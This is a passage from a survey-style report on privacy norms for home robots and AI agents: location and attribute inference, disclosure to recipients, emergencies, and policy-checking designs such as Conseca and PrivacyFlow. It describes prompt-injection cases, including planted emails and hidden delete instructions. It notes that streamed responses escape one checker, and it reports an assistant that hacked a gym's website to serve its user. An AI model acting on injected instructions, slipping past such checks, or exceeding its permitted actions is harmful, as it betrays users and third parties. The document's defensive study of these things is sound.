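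### What models infer from streets, people and rooms

Researchers have measured inferences about location most precisely. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the place. The models listed the visual clues in each photo, then used web searches to narrow down the country, city and street. Gemini-3-Flash placed 26% of the photos within 1 km of the correct location and 58% within 25 km, compared with 17% and 48% for GPT-5-mini. Both are low-cost models, and the procedure cost less than 20 cents a photo.

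The clues to the region were mostly plants, climate and terrain. Precise answers depended on smaller details, above all signs, which appeared in 69% of the photos that Gemini placed within 1 km. Blurring faces and number plates would therefore leave many of the most useful clues in the picture.

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used photos closer to what smart glasses might capture, including selfies and pictures of homes in California. Given three guesses per photo, GPT-5 came within 564 metres, the limit California law uses to define precise location data, for 22% of the photos. The reasoning models were about twice as accurate at that distance as non-experts recruited online. This comparison excludes Anthropic's models, which often gave no usable answer.

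A household robot already has its home's address, so these results matter mainly once its pictures are sent outside the home. A contractor who labels training footage that has no names or addresses attached could still find out where some of it came from. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* adds that companies might make money from locations they infer.

*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked models and 60 human volunteers to infer age, income, occupation and other attributes from 508 everyday videos gathered from 58 people in China. The paper describes the models as superhuman, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from still frames, did no better overall than the volunteers at choosing the right occupation from 22 options. It was right for about 29% of the videos, and the volunteers for 30%. The volunteers always answered, whereas the model declined to answer for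 57% of the videos and was right 68% of the time when it did answer. This selectivity is still valuable to an operator with thousands of customers, who can act on the answers the model gives and ignore the cases where it declines.

People who wear a camera are exposed too, even though it points away from them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *EgoPrivacy* that models could recover a wearer's gender, race, identity or surroundings from first-person video with 70–80% accuracy. The gender and race figures are less impressive than they sound, because the models chose between only two genders and three races. Visible hands can reveal a lot about the wearer, and matching the video to footage from other cameras made the demographic guesses more accurate.

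A robot can also reveal information without sending any pictures. In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) simulated robots that kept their camera images private and exported only what a task needed, such as a map of the free floor space. Three kinds of map were equally good for navigation, but a program given a slightly altered map matched it to the right home 53% of the time with one kind and 97% with another. Recognising a real home from a map made on a different day would be harder. The more abstract maps were not reliably safer, since two of the three kinds swapped places in the ranking when the researchers repeated the test in other simulated houses.

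### Whether an unshared inference can violate a norm

Suppose the robot concludes that the resident has diabetes and tells nobody. People who think this violates no norm can point out that the conclusion has not flowed to anyone, and that the diagnosis is as private as before if no person can learn it. A human carer who sees the insulin pen can't help drawing the same conclusion, and nobody thinks she has wronged the resident by noticing. She would violate the norms of care only if she gossiped about it. In their audit, Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues similarly don't treat deriving an attribute as a violation in itself, but judge it by its purpose and context.

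Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the core violation in the diabetes case is the "creation and persistence" of the new information inside the agent. The comparison with the carer is weaker than it looks, because what she notices stays in her own head, whereas a company may be able to read what its robot has stored. The robot might also act on its conclusion later, by no longer offering the resident dessert or by recommending products, and the resident would not know why. She also had no chance to withhold the information. In *Is it always watching?*, a 2025 interview study of home robots, one participant called it "a little bit creepy" that Google knew things she had never directly told it, and she thought a robot might infer even more.

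Much of this disagreement is about what "unshared" means. Under the test used for recordings, a conclusion flows if somebody can learn it from the agent. If the robot saves "diabetes" in a profile that the operator can open, the operator is a recipient, the information type is a diagnosis, and the transmission principle is "without her knowledge". That is a prima facie violation for a robot she bought to carry laundry. If the conclusion exists only while the robot plans its next movement, nothing has flowed.

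An agent's conclusion can affect someone even when nobody can read it. Suppose a shop's agent infers that a customer has diabetes, shows her a higher price for sugar-free biscuits and then deletes the inference. She has paid more because of her health, but no person has learned anything, so there is no flow to object to under the five parameters. Datta's proposed sixth parameter, use, would cover this case. Without it, the complaint has to be about unfair treatment instead of privacy.

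In this test, "can learn" could reasonably cover whatever an operator could infer with tools it has or can easily get. If it covered everything that anyone might ever infer, an operator with a year of stored video would already hold every conclusion a future model could draw from it, which is absurd. But it would be just as odd to ignore a conclusion the operator could get for 20 cents. On this reading, an archive becomes more revealing as models improve, even if nobody adds to it, so an operator should reassess its old footage whenever it adopts a new model.

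### When the inference is false

At 96%, the robot will be wrong about one in every 28 people it flags. It can still invade these people's privacy, even though it has learned nothing true about their health. If its conclusion reaches an employer, the employer may act on it whether or not it is true. The norm against telling employers about people's health has no exception for mistakes, so contextual integrity can treat the false report as the same type of information as a true one.

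The resident may also have to give up some privacy to correct the error. If the pen contains a weight-loss drug instead of insulin, she can correct the mistake only by saying so. And she can't correct a conclusion she has never heard of, which is perhaps the best argument for taking stored inferences seriously before anyone shares them.

Stored inferences can also go out of date, as Zhang and colleagues warn. Diabetes that develops during pregnancy, for example, usually goes away after the birth, but a robot that inferred it might still be planning meals around it months later. An agent should therefore store a date and a probability with each inference it keeps.

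An agent's own explanations are not a dependable check on its inferences. In the study of everyday videos, one model guessed that the person filming was a woman partly because the camera moved slowly and stayed low, and that she was single because nobody else appeared. Explanations like these at least reveal a stereotype. Others were misleading because models cited common objects such as phones as evidence when the phones were making their answers worse. An auditor would learn more by blurring the phone and checking whether the answer changes, as the researchers did.

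### The present and the distant future

From the same habits, a robot might conclude that the resident has diabetes now, or predict that she is likely to develop it in 15 years. Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi use the term "data distance" for how psychologically distant a person feels from something an AI system has generated about them. People tend to think of the far future as more abstract, so a forecast may feel less like information about themselves.

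They tested this in a vignette survey of 598 people, which Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise among the talks at the 2026 symposium. The vignettes varied the type of information, its data distance and the recipient (an advertiser, a government agency, a technology firm or a medical team). Respondents considered it more appropriate to pass on inferences about the present than predictions about the distant future, especially when the information concerned identity or major life events. They also felt more ownership of inferences closer to their current lives.

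It is surprising that forecasts scored lower than current diagnoses, since a diagnosis seems more damaging than a vague forecast. Perhaps respondents trusted the forecasts less, in which case the low scores partly reflect doubts about accuracy. A survey that stated how accurate each output was could test this explanation. It may also matter that a person can disprove a claim about her present health with a blood test, but would have to wait until 2041 to disprove a forecast for that year.

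The purpose of AI-generated outputs is often unclear, so the researchers gave them purposes in the public interest. The scores may therefore be higher than they would be for commercial uses. Respondents judged whether it was appropriate to pass an output on, so their answers do not settle whether an agent may draw a conclusion without sharing it. The practical lesson for operators is to treat "has diabetes" and "may develop diabetes" as different information types, because permission to share one does not cover the other.

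### What a ban on inference would cost

Agents need to infer some things about people. A driverless taxi has to work out that a pedestrian is about to step into the road, and a home robot has to tell someone who has fallen from someone lying down for a nap. The simplest remedy, forbidding agents to infer anything about people, would prevent both if taken literally.

A ban limited to sensitive inferences is more plausible, but an agent often has to infer that something is sensitive before it can leave it alone. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of this problem. In one kind of scene, a person hides something, such as pill bottles that the children shouldn't see. Somebody who doesn't know this later tells the robot to move everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. The robot can protect the secret only if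 it connects the request with what it saw earlier. The best model got the balance between the request and the secret exactly right in only 51% of cases.

In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had people judge how precisely a model should say where each of 1,200 photos was taken. A model can usually give the exact location of a tourist at a famous landmark, but it should not locate a political protest. When asked directly, GPT-5 gave a more precise location than it should have 47.6% of the time.

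In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such errors in four smaller models. When they gave one of Meta's Llama models a written privacy policy, the share of answers that revealed too much fell from 41% to 24%. But the share that revealed too little rose from 21% to 41%, so the model gave fewer appropriate answers.

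They also found that a simple statistical probe of the models' internal states, taken before each answer, predicted the appropriate level of detail better than the answers did. They used this signal to steer each answer towards more or less detail. For the Llama model, both kinds of error then fell below their original rates, to 28% and 18%. The steering controls what a model says but does not stop it from working out the location.

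An operator can also have the agent draw a less specific conclusion. A robot that helps with cooking needs to conclude only that a resident wants meals without added sugar, not why. Xu and Ayday tested a similar substitution with simulated robots that had to find an object. The robots exported only the area to search instead of the object's name. They still succeeded 99.5% of the time, while the score of a program trying to guess the type of object fell from 1 to 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1.

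Some help, such as reminders to take insulin, does depend on the diagnosis. The robot can ask the resident whether she wants them, a choice she would not have if it silently acted on its inference. It should wait until she is alone, because the question would reveal its guess to anyone who overheard.

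## Sharing and acting: disclosure, intrusion and emergencies

When a home robot mentions somebody's insulin to one person at dinner, it also tells everyone else at the table. An embedded agent can also inform people by moving an object or opening a door, and in an emergency it may have to tell strangers things it should normally keep private. Whether an information flow like these is appropriate depends largely on who receives the information and on what terms.

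### Seven kinds of recipient

The examples below are invented. Each transmission principle is one that could make the flow appropriate.

| Recipient | Example | Possible transmission principle |
|---|---|---|
| Others in the room | A visitor hears a reminder to take tablets | The resident has chosen to hear reminders in company |
| Other household members | A flatmate asks when another flatmate came home | With that flatmate's agreement, under a rule that applies to everyone |
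| The operator | A manufacturer receives a fault report | For the repair only, then deleted |
| Other agents | A home robot arranges a delivery with a courier's robot | Only what the delivery requires, with no reuse |
| Employers | A warehouse robot reports that someone is hurt | To get help or remove a hazard, and not to assess the worker |
| Insurers | A care robot's record of a fall supports a claim | At the resident's request, for that claim only |
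| Police | A driverless taxi has video of a crash | Under a court order, or at the victim's request |

It is easy to overlook other people who may hear what an agent says. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents seemed willing to let a robot mention their hobbies and old jobs in small talk, but one caregiver objected to it discussing family or health in the hallway.

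Sharing information between relatives can be harder to judge. In *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices*, Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan (2016) imagine a robot that comforts a dying man. One night while he sleeps, his children discuss clearing out the house after his death, and one of them accidentally switches the robot on. The next day, it prompts him about clearing out his house. His children had waited until he was asleep to talk, though he might seem entitled to hear a conversation that was partly about him. A robot could avoid this mistake by repeating what it overhears only to people who were present, unless one of them asks it to pass on a message.

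An agent sharing information with another agent has to judge both whether the information is relevant to the task and whether the people behind the other agent may have it. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) labels the two separately in a set of tests for office assistants that several employees share. An assistant scheduling a meeting may need to pass on that someone is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment. Similarly, a courier's robot needs to know which door to use, but not that the resident can't manage the front steps.

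Employers use information to make decisions about the people it describes. In a study that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise, Brad Stenger and Yuanyuan Feng interviewed seven college athletes about tracking devices. The athletes felt worse about sharing data on injuries and setbacks than data on sleep and nutrition, perhaps because they thought it could similarly affect whether they were picked for the team.

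Focus groups in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) worried that data from elderly care centres could reach insurers. Sedenberg and colleagues describe how this might happen to a woman with early Alzheimer's disease. She uses a robot in a medical study, then buys it to use at home, where US health privacy law no longer covers her data. The data is sold on, and she can't switch her life insurance. Consent would be a weak safeguard, because an insurer that offers a discount for sharing a robot's records may assume that people who refuse have something to hide.

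### What people want a robot to say about them

Dietrich, Krüger and Weisswange (2023), in *What should a robot disclose about me?*, studied disclosures meant to help the person they are about. They showed 155 people a video about David, an older man, and his social robot, Natsu. Each participant then read 15 or 16 short scenes in which David has a visitor and Natsu knows something that might be useful to mention. In one, David has been looking for his blood pressure medication and the visitor could help him search. The visitor was a relative, a friend or someone David hardly knew. Participants chose the most appropriate of four responses.

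| Response | What Natsu does | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | States the information | 21% |
| Abstracted | Refers to it in more general terms | 44% |
| Non-verbal | Hints at it with an expression or symbol | 18% |
| No behaviour | Discloses nothing | 17% |

Participants were more open with relatives than with friends, but the difference between friends and people David hardly knew was not significant. The relationship mattered a great deal when Natsu could mention a strange cough or that David had worn the same clothes for days, but little for back pain.

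Participants ranked health as the most sensitive topic, yet they were more willing to let Natsu disclose health information than David's moods or activities. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the source may explain this. Natsu had observed all the moods and activities, whereas some of the health information came from David. People may mind less when a robot repeats what they told it than when it reports what it noticed. The researchers didn't vary the source separately, so this is a guess, but it would fit people's unease about inferences.

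The scenes favoured disclosure, because David stood to gain in all of them and the video showed him as keen on his robot. Most participants were under 30 and were judging on behalf of a much older man. None of the four responses was to ask David first, as a tactful friend might.

A later pilot with 22 people, *Users' Perception on Appropriateness of Robotic Coaching Assistant's Disclosure Behaviors* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2024), compared a robot that answered a health coach's questions about someone's smartwatch data with one that volunteered the data. On a scale from 1 to 5, answering scored higher than volunteering for step counts (4.36 against 3.18) and heart rate (3.36 against 2.36), but not for sleep. With 11 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

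*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2025) showed 200 people four videos in which a robot tells a coach about a client's exercise and about a "date night" that might indicate intimate activity. In two of the videos, the robot first asks the client for permission, and the client approves everything. Those two scored 4.17 and 4.75 out of 7 for appropriateness, compared with 2.77 and 2.94 for the others. The coach heard about the date night in all four, so the higher scores reflect the conditions under which the information was shared rather than what was shared. Explaining what the robot had collected did not clearly raise the scores, although the design could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the robot speaking unprompted.

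Half the participants wanted the robot to ask both before the session and during it. All but one of the rest wanted it to ask only beforehand, when they were alone with it. Asking in private is sensible, because a client who says "don't tell her about Tuesday" in front of the coach reveals that there is something about Tuesday to hide.

### Disclosing and intruding without words

A robot can protect information by how it moves. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *For You, Not for Everyone*, had a robot teach 40 people some Japanese while another person sat about two metres away. The robot gave every learner the same scripted criticism, including "I didn't know that Japanese pronunciation could be butchered like that." It spoke the criticism aloud to half of them. With the rest, it looked for the bystander, turned its body and screen away from that person, and displayed the words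 silently.

Learners rated the robot that turned away as much more aware of privacy (5.84 against 3.36 out of 7). They also reported less embarrassment on average (2.75 against 3.85), but the study was too small for this difference to be conclusive. One learner still felt awkward because the bystander might notice a bad performance.

Turning away can also reveal information. The robot turned its screen away only to deliver criticism, so a bystander who watched long enough could work out what the turn meant. A robot that also turned its screen away for praise would reveal less.

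Other movements disclose information by accident. Suppose a woman has hidden her husband's birthday present behind a box, and a robot moves the box while tidying in front of him. The information and the recipient are the ones she intended, but the robot has violated the transmission principle, "not before his birthday". A privacy filter for speech would not prevent this. *CONFIDANT* (2022), for example, is a controller for conversational robots that uses details such as topic and relationships to judge what is private in a conversation. To protect the present, it would also have to check what the robot is about to move and who is watching.

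A found letter calls for similar care. Reading it aloud in front of visitors to find out whose it is would disclose the addressee's affairs and perhaps the writer's. Even announcing "a letter from the fertility clinic" reveals too much. The robot could hand the letter over face down.

Entering a bedroom without knocking is a different kind of wrong, because the robot may learn nothing. The person inside expected to be alone and no longer is, even if the camera is off. *Rethinking privacy in the age of social robots*, a Delft University of Technology thesis, argues that robot ethics generally treats privacy as the appropriate distribution of information and so misses other harms. As with the bathroom robot that keeps nothing, contextual integrity gives no grounds for objecting unless people in the hall can see in through the open door. Operators therefore need separate rules about entry, distance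 and touch, and a rule about knocking should also require the robot to wait for an answer.

### A parent asks about a teenager

Suppose a mother comes home on Sunday and asks the household robot what her 15-year-old son did the night before. The robot knows that two friends came round, that they drank some beer and that one of them cried about a break-up.

The mother has a good claim to some of this. She is responsible for her son's safety, and she could reasonably ask a neighbour whether there had been a party. But a neighbour would know only what they could hear from next door, while the robot may have heard every conversation. Family life is also meant to raise someone who can eventually manage without supervision, which is difficult if the robot reports on every evening. The friend who cried is a bystander whose break-up has nothing to do with the son's safety.

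The closest evidence comes from schools. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that the high-school students Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed were generally most comfortable with parents seeing their educational data, often more so than with teachers. About half felt uneasy about software that tracked their devices or behaviour. Students may therefore accept parents seeing their data without accepting surveillance as a way to collect it, though their views about monitoring in a living room could differ from those about a school laptop.

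The robot could reasonably tell the mother about danger and about breaches of rules the family agreed in advance, such as no alcohol, and refer her to her son for the rest. He should know this before Saturday. A few people interviewed for *Is it always watching?* wanted a home robot to explain its privacy practices, and here that would be fairer than leaving the explanation to the manual.

It is hard for a robot to refuse to answer without revealing something. If it tells a mother "nothing happened" after her son's quiet evenings and "you'd better ask him" after the others, she can infer from the second answer that something happened. To avoid this, the robot would have to refuse every time, even when he spent the night doing homework. Lying would also avoid the problem, but then the mother could not trust the robot when it said that he was safe.

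Adults who live together have less claim to such reports about each other. A man may own the robot, but he isn't responsible for supervising his wife. If he asks when she got home, the robot should suggest he ask her, and it should do the same if she asks about him.

### Police requests for footage

In 2023, someone tried to load a delivery robot into a truck in Los Angeles. Its operator, Serve Robotics, gave video to the police, some on its own initiative and some after a subpoena, according to Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA*. The police said they get such video only when the robot company is the victim of a crime, Quintana (2023) reported in *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted “Bot-Napping”*.

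Few people would object to a shop handing over video of its own burglary, and this case is similar. But Serve gave a much broader reason for sharing. Audacy's *LAPD addresses use of robot video footage in arrests* quotes a blog post in which the company said that sharing was in the best interest of "trust and safety in our community". The same reason could justify handing over video of any crime that a robot passes. The limit the police described protects pedestrians better, although they were describing practice and the company did not promise to keep to it.

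Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has a stricter rule. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in November 2026 that the company considers releasing video to the police only in response to formal legal requests, such as search warrants and court orders. EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* adds that the company reviews the scope of each request first. A court order is a good transmission principle for video of strangers because someone other than the police and the company decides, and the police have to explain what they need.

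The rule can keep evidence from police. Police around Phoenix repeatedly asked Waymo for video of hit-and-runs involving its cars and did not get it, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026). Most of those cases remain unsolved, though the video might not have solved them. An operator could reduce this problem by also releasing a short clip of a collision when the injured person asks for it. The driver who fled has little claim to keep the number plate private, and the operator could still require a court order for everything else the car filmed that day.

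A rule about requests doesn't limit what a company volunteers. In July 2026, Waymo disabled one of its taxis in San Mateo, California, and alerted the police to its two 15-year-old passengers. Police said the teenagers were drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from the car (Neuman, 2026, *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*). No court reviewed this disclosure beforehand, and in a real emergency there would be no time for that. Calling the police is easy to defend if the guns might have been real, but if they were plainly toys, a warning through the car's speakers and a call to a parent would have been better.

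The police then wrote on Facebook, "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" The public had no part in keeping anyone safe, so an emergency can't justify that second flow, even if it justified the first.

### Does danger to life override privacy?

The argument for disclosure in emergencies often grows into an argument for constant monitoring:

1. Saving a life matters more than keeping information private.
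2. An agent can sometimes save a life by telling someone what it knows.
3. So in those cases it should tell them, whatever the norms say.
4. It can recognise every such case only if it monitors people all the time.
5. So it should monitor people all the time.

The first three steps are mostly right, but they exaggerate the conflict with norms. A neighbour who calls an ambulance breaks no norm, because most contexts already allow for emergencies. In the 2018 smart-home survey, too, an emergency usually changed people's ratings. Under contextual integrity, "to prevent serious harm" can be a transmission principle like any other. Step 3 has exceptions, since an adult who understands the danger may refuse help. For example, a man with a terminal illness may have decided not to go back to hospital.

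Step 5 does not follow. Monitoring affects everyone in the house every day, while emergencies are rare, and an alarm pendant or a floor pressure sensor may detect many of them. Monitoring can also make people less safe. Teenagers who know the robot reports drinking may drink in a park instead, where no one will notice if one of them stops breathing.

When an agent raises the alarm, it should normally start with the person who seems to be in trouble, then try a contact that person has chosen, then the ambulance service. It should alert the police mainly when someone is threatening someone else. In that case it should not ask the victim aloud whether she wants help, because the attacker would hear.

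The robot's emergency message can be short: where the person is, what happened, whether she responds and how to get in. Paramedics may also need medical details. If the robot has inferred that she has diabetes, it can report the insulin pen on the table instead, because they can check that and the inference may be wrong. The robot doesn't need to send the ambulance service last week's video or tell her insurer about the call.

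### Missed emergencies and false alarms

How sure the agent must be that an emergency is real before alerting someone depends on the harm of missing a real emergency, *M*, and the harm of a false alarm, *F*. If *p* is the probability that the emergency is real, alerting someone is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means that *p* must be greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The same evidence can justify telling one recipient and not another. If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as sending a resident's daughter a needless text message, the robot should text her whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1%. If missing it is only four times as bad as sending armed police to the wrong house, the robot should not call them if the probability is below 20%.

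Suppose a group of robots sees 1,020 people lying still on the floor in one year. Twenty need help, and the other 1,000 are resting, stretching or playing. On a strict setting, the robots report 15 of the 20 and 10 of the others. On a sensitive setting, they report 19 of the 20 and 100 of the others. A third option is to use the sensitive setting but first ask "Are you all right?" and wait 30 seconds. Suppose 90 of the 100 people who would otherwise have been reported needlessly say yes, and so does one confused person who needs help.

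| Setting | Emergencies reported | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15 | 5 | 10 | 60% |
| Sensitive | 19 | 1 | 100 | 16% |
| Sensitive, but asks first | 18 | 2 | 10 | 64% |

Moving from the strict to the sensitive setting finds four more emergencies and causes 90 more false alarms, or 22.5 for each extra emergency. That may be acceptable if a false alarm only sends a text message, but not if it leads someone to break down the door. A daughter who finds that five out of six alerts are false may also stop checking them.

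A robot that asks first finds three more emergencies than it would on the strict setting, without causing more false alarms. Compared with the sensitive setting, it misses one more emergency but avoids 90 false alarms. The 30-second delay could matter to someone who has stopped breathing, so a robot that detects this should call for help at once and ask while it waits.

The totals don't show who gets the false alarms. A resident who lies on the floor every morning to ease her back could receive dozens, while most households receive none. She should be able to tell the robot about this without switching off its help for the rest of the day.

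## How an agent can decide

When the man in the pharmacy asks what the young woman was looking for, the robot has a second or two to decide what to say. That is too short for a vignette survey or an inquiry, so its developers must give it a way to apply norms on the spot. They can write the norms as logical rules, check each act against a policy, have a model predict what recipients could deduce, or train the agent with people's corrections. A good agent would probably combine several methods. Corrections are the riskiest to rely on alone, because the people who correct an agent are seldom the bystanders it films.

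### Norms as logical rules

In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, wrote informational norms in temporal logic, which adds operators for time, such as "always" and "at some earlier point", to ordinary logic. They used it to express parts of three US privacy laws, on health records, financial data and children's data online. A program can check a message against norms written this way before the message goes out.

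An invented rule for the pharmacy, in that style but with simplified notation, could be:

```
□ ∀ p1, p2, q, m, t :
    send(p1, p2, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t)
    ∧ inrole(p1, pharmacy) ∧ inrole(q, customer)
    ∧ t ∈ visit-details ∧ p2 ≠ q
    → ◆ send(q, p1, permit(p2, t))
```

The box means "always", ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and the black diamond means "at some earlier point". The formula means that the pharmacy may send someone other than the customer a message (m) with details of her visit only if she has already told the pharmacy that this person may have this type of information. It includes all five parameters: the sender (p1), the recipient (p2), the subject (q), the information type (t) and, in the last line, the transmission principle.

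Under this rule, permission lasts forever, even if the customer withdraws it. The temporal logic operator "since" can fix this by requiring that she has not withdrawn her permission since she last gave it. Rules about future duties need a deadline. If a rule only requires a pharmacy to delete video "eventually", no one can ever show that the pharmacy has broken it, because the pharmacy could still delete the video later.

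Barth and colleagues distinguished positive norms, which allow a flow, from negative norms, which set conditions on it. A flow must satisfy at least one positive norm of its context and all of the negative ones. The pharmacy rule is negative, so a message that meets it still needs a positive norm to allow it. An agent that follows this scheme refuses any flow that no positive norm allows, so it can always decide, even where norms are missing. However, it would also refuse to warn customers about contaminated spinach until somebody wrote a norm allowing the warning.

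Logical rules give the same answer every time, and customers can read and dispute them, but somebody has to write them. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes social norms as varied, subjective and changing, which makes them hard to encode completely. A rule-checking program also needs its facts supplied to it. It can determine that a message with details of a visit needs permission, but it can't detect that "You should congratulate your sister" contains such details.

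### A policy for each task

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, have a language model write the rules afresh for each task. Their system, Conseca, works in three steps:

1. The user gives the agent a task. Conseca passes it to a language model, along with descriptions of the agent's tools and some trusted context. This is information an attacker is unlikely to control, such as the user's own list of contacts.
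2. The model writes a policy for that task. For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, within what limits, and why.
3. Before each act, an ordinary program compares the act with the policy. It either lets the act go ahead or blocks it and gives the agent the reason, and the agent can then try something else or ask the user.

The third step protects against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in text that an agent reads, such as an email, hijack the agent. Even if the agent follows those instructions, they can't influence the separate program that checks its actions.

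In one example, Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The agent's policy lets it send emails only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids deleting anything. This would stop an email to an outsider, but the policy doesn't limit the body of the email, so the agent could still send one colleague's diagnosis to another. A policy based on contextual integrity would also have to cover whom the information is about and what type it is, which are much harder to check by matching patterns in text.

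Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks with files and email. On average, the agent completed 14 of them with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and 12 with Conseca. It completed none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The researchers also planted an email with an instruction to forward messages about security problems to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user's task was to carry out the requests in urgent emails. The trial was small and its tasks were invented, but it suggests that a policy written for a particular task can block inappropriate acts and still let the agent complete almost as many tasks as a policy that forbids only deletion.

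Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge two basic limits. A policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of norms and of the user's wishes. The model also sees only trusted context, so it can't plan for actions that depend on anything else, such as requests in an email from the user's manager.

The second limit would be severe in a shop, where almost everything a robot senses comes from people it has no reason to trust. But the limit would sometimes help. The man's claim to be the customer's brother is untrusted, so it wouldn't be used to write the policy, and he couldn't loosen the rules by making his story more convincing.

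### Allow, refuse or ask

Conseca's design is now part of Google Cloud's platform for business agents, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the product, which Google offers as a preview. Each action an agent proposes must be consistent with both the user's request and rules that a company's legal or compliance staff write in plain language.

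In Google's example, a finance team's agent may send unreleased results only to addresses inside the company. A check on the agent's actions allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an investor. In another case, a document contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts, and the check blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

A language model judges every act here, whereas in Conseca a model writes the policy and an ordinary program applies it. The model can probably recognise that "You should congratulate your sister" is about a pregnancy. But its verdicts may vary, as a Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec warns, and customers should try it out before letting it block anything. The product also doesn't check streamed responses, which the agent's model starts sending before it has finished composing them. A robot that starts talking before its model has finished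 the sentence would therefore escape the check.

Checking an act against the user's request would also work badly in the pharmacy. The man is the user, and he has asked about the woman, so an answer would match his request. Only a company rule could stop the agent from answering. In an office, a user's request usually counts in favour of an act, but in a shop the person asking may be the one who shouldn't have the information.

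Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, a workshop report published in October 2026, centres its design on this kind of check. A detailed Korean summary, *Google이 공개한 AI 에이전트 프라이버시와 보안의 51가지 이슈에 대한 워크숍 보고서* (박, 2026), explains that a "contextual policy engine" examines an agent's actions before they run. It illustrates this by sorting actions into those to allow, refuse or ask the user about. The Google report, whose 66 authors include Nissenbaum, bases its standard of appropriate behaviour on contextual integrity and lists 51 open problems instead of presenting a finished system.

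The report separates privacy, which concerns acts that share information, from security, which means that an agent's other acts do no harm. This distinction is useful for robots. Telling a visitor about someone's tablets would be a privacy failure. Entering a bedroom without knocking could come under security, so it would not matter that contextual integrity doesn't cover it. A single engine could check both.

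The report also argues that agents should sometimes follow instructions from outsiders. If a comment on a children's website tells agents not to swear, they should comply. A delivery robot should obey a "no cameras" sign on a clinic door, even though its operator did not put the sign there. An agent can also behave badly while serving its user. In one of the report's cases, an AI assistant in Australia hacked a gym's website in August 2026 because its user wanted a place in an exercise class.

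Agents already rely heavily on asking users to confirm risky acts. According to the report, this may lead to confirmation fatigue as agents take on longer tasks and delegate to other agents. A user who has already approved forty requests that day is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

### Simulating what a recipient could deduce

A policy check can pass a message that contains no secret but lets the recipient work one out. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that sent a manager an agenda mentioning deviations from a procedure and "remediation actions". The agenda didn't mention an audit, but it revealed to the manager that a confidential one was under way.

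PrivacyFlow tries to catch such leaks by having language models plan a task in stages before the agent does anything:

1. Triage. A model rates how sensitive the information is and looks for flows that would cross contexts.
2. Planning. It splits the task into steps and cuts the information down to what each step needs. It labels each piece with its subject, its sensitivity, who created it and why, and notes what each recipient already knows.
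3. Simulation. Another model takes the part of each recipient, combines the new information with what that person knows, and lists anything sensitive they could now deduce.
4. Flow analysis. A checker compares every flow with the norms of the context it came from, treating the deductions as if the agent had disclosed them outright.
5. Verdict. A judge approves the plan, blocks it or consults the user. It can first send the plan back for the agent to leave something out, make it vaguer or mask it. It blocks high-risk flows about third parties however useful they are.

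A separate agent then carries out the approved plan. Microsoft Research's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a simpler related method, PrivacyChecker, which extracts the five parameters of each flow in a single prompt and decides whether to allow the flow.

Staab and colleagues tested PrivacyFlow with six models on 986 sequences of office tasks. PrivacyFlow reduced the share of steps with a leak by 53% to 80%. The table gives the results for three of the models, without and with PrivacyFlow. The task score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the agent did what the user asked.

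| Model | Sequences with no leak | Average task score | Steps on which it consulted the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53% → 75% | 0.97 → 0.94 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% → 69% | 0.96 → 0.91 | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38% → 75% | 0.92 → 0.77 | 89% |

The figures for whole sequences are low because a single leak makes a sequence of about six tasks count as a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked nothing on 83% of single steps without PrivacyFlow, but 0.83 to the sixth power is about 0.33. A household robot that made dozens of disclosures a day at that rate would leak almost every day.

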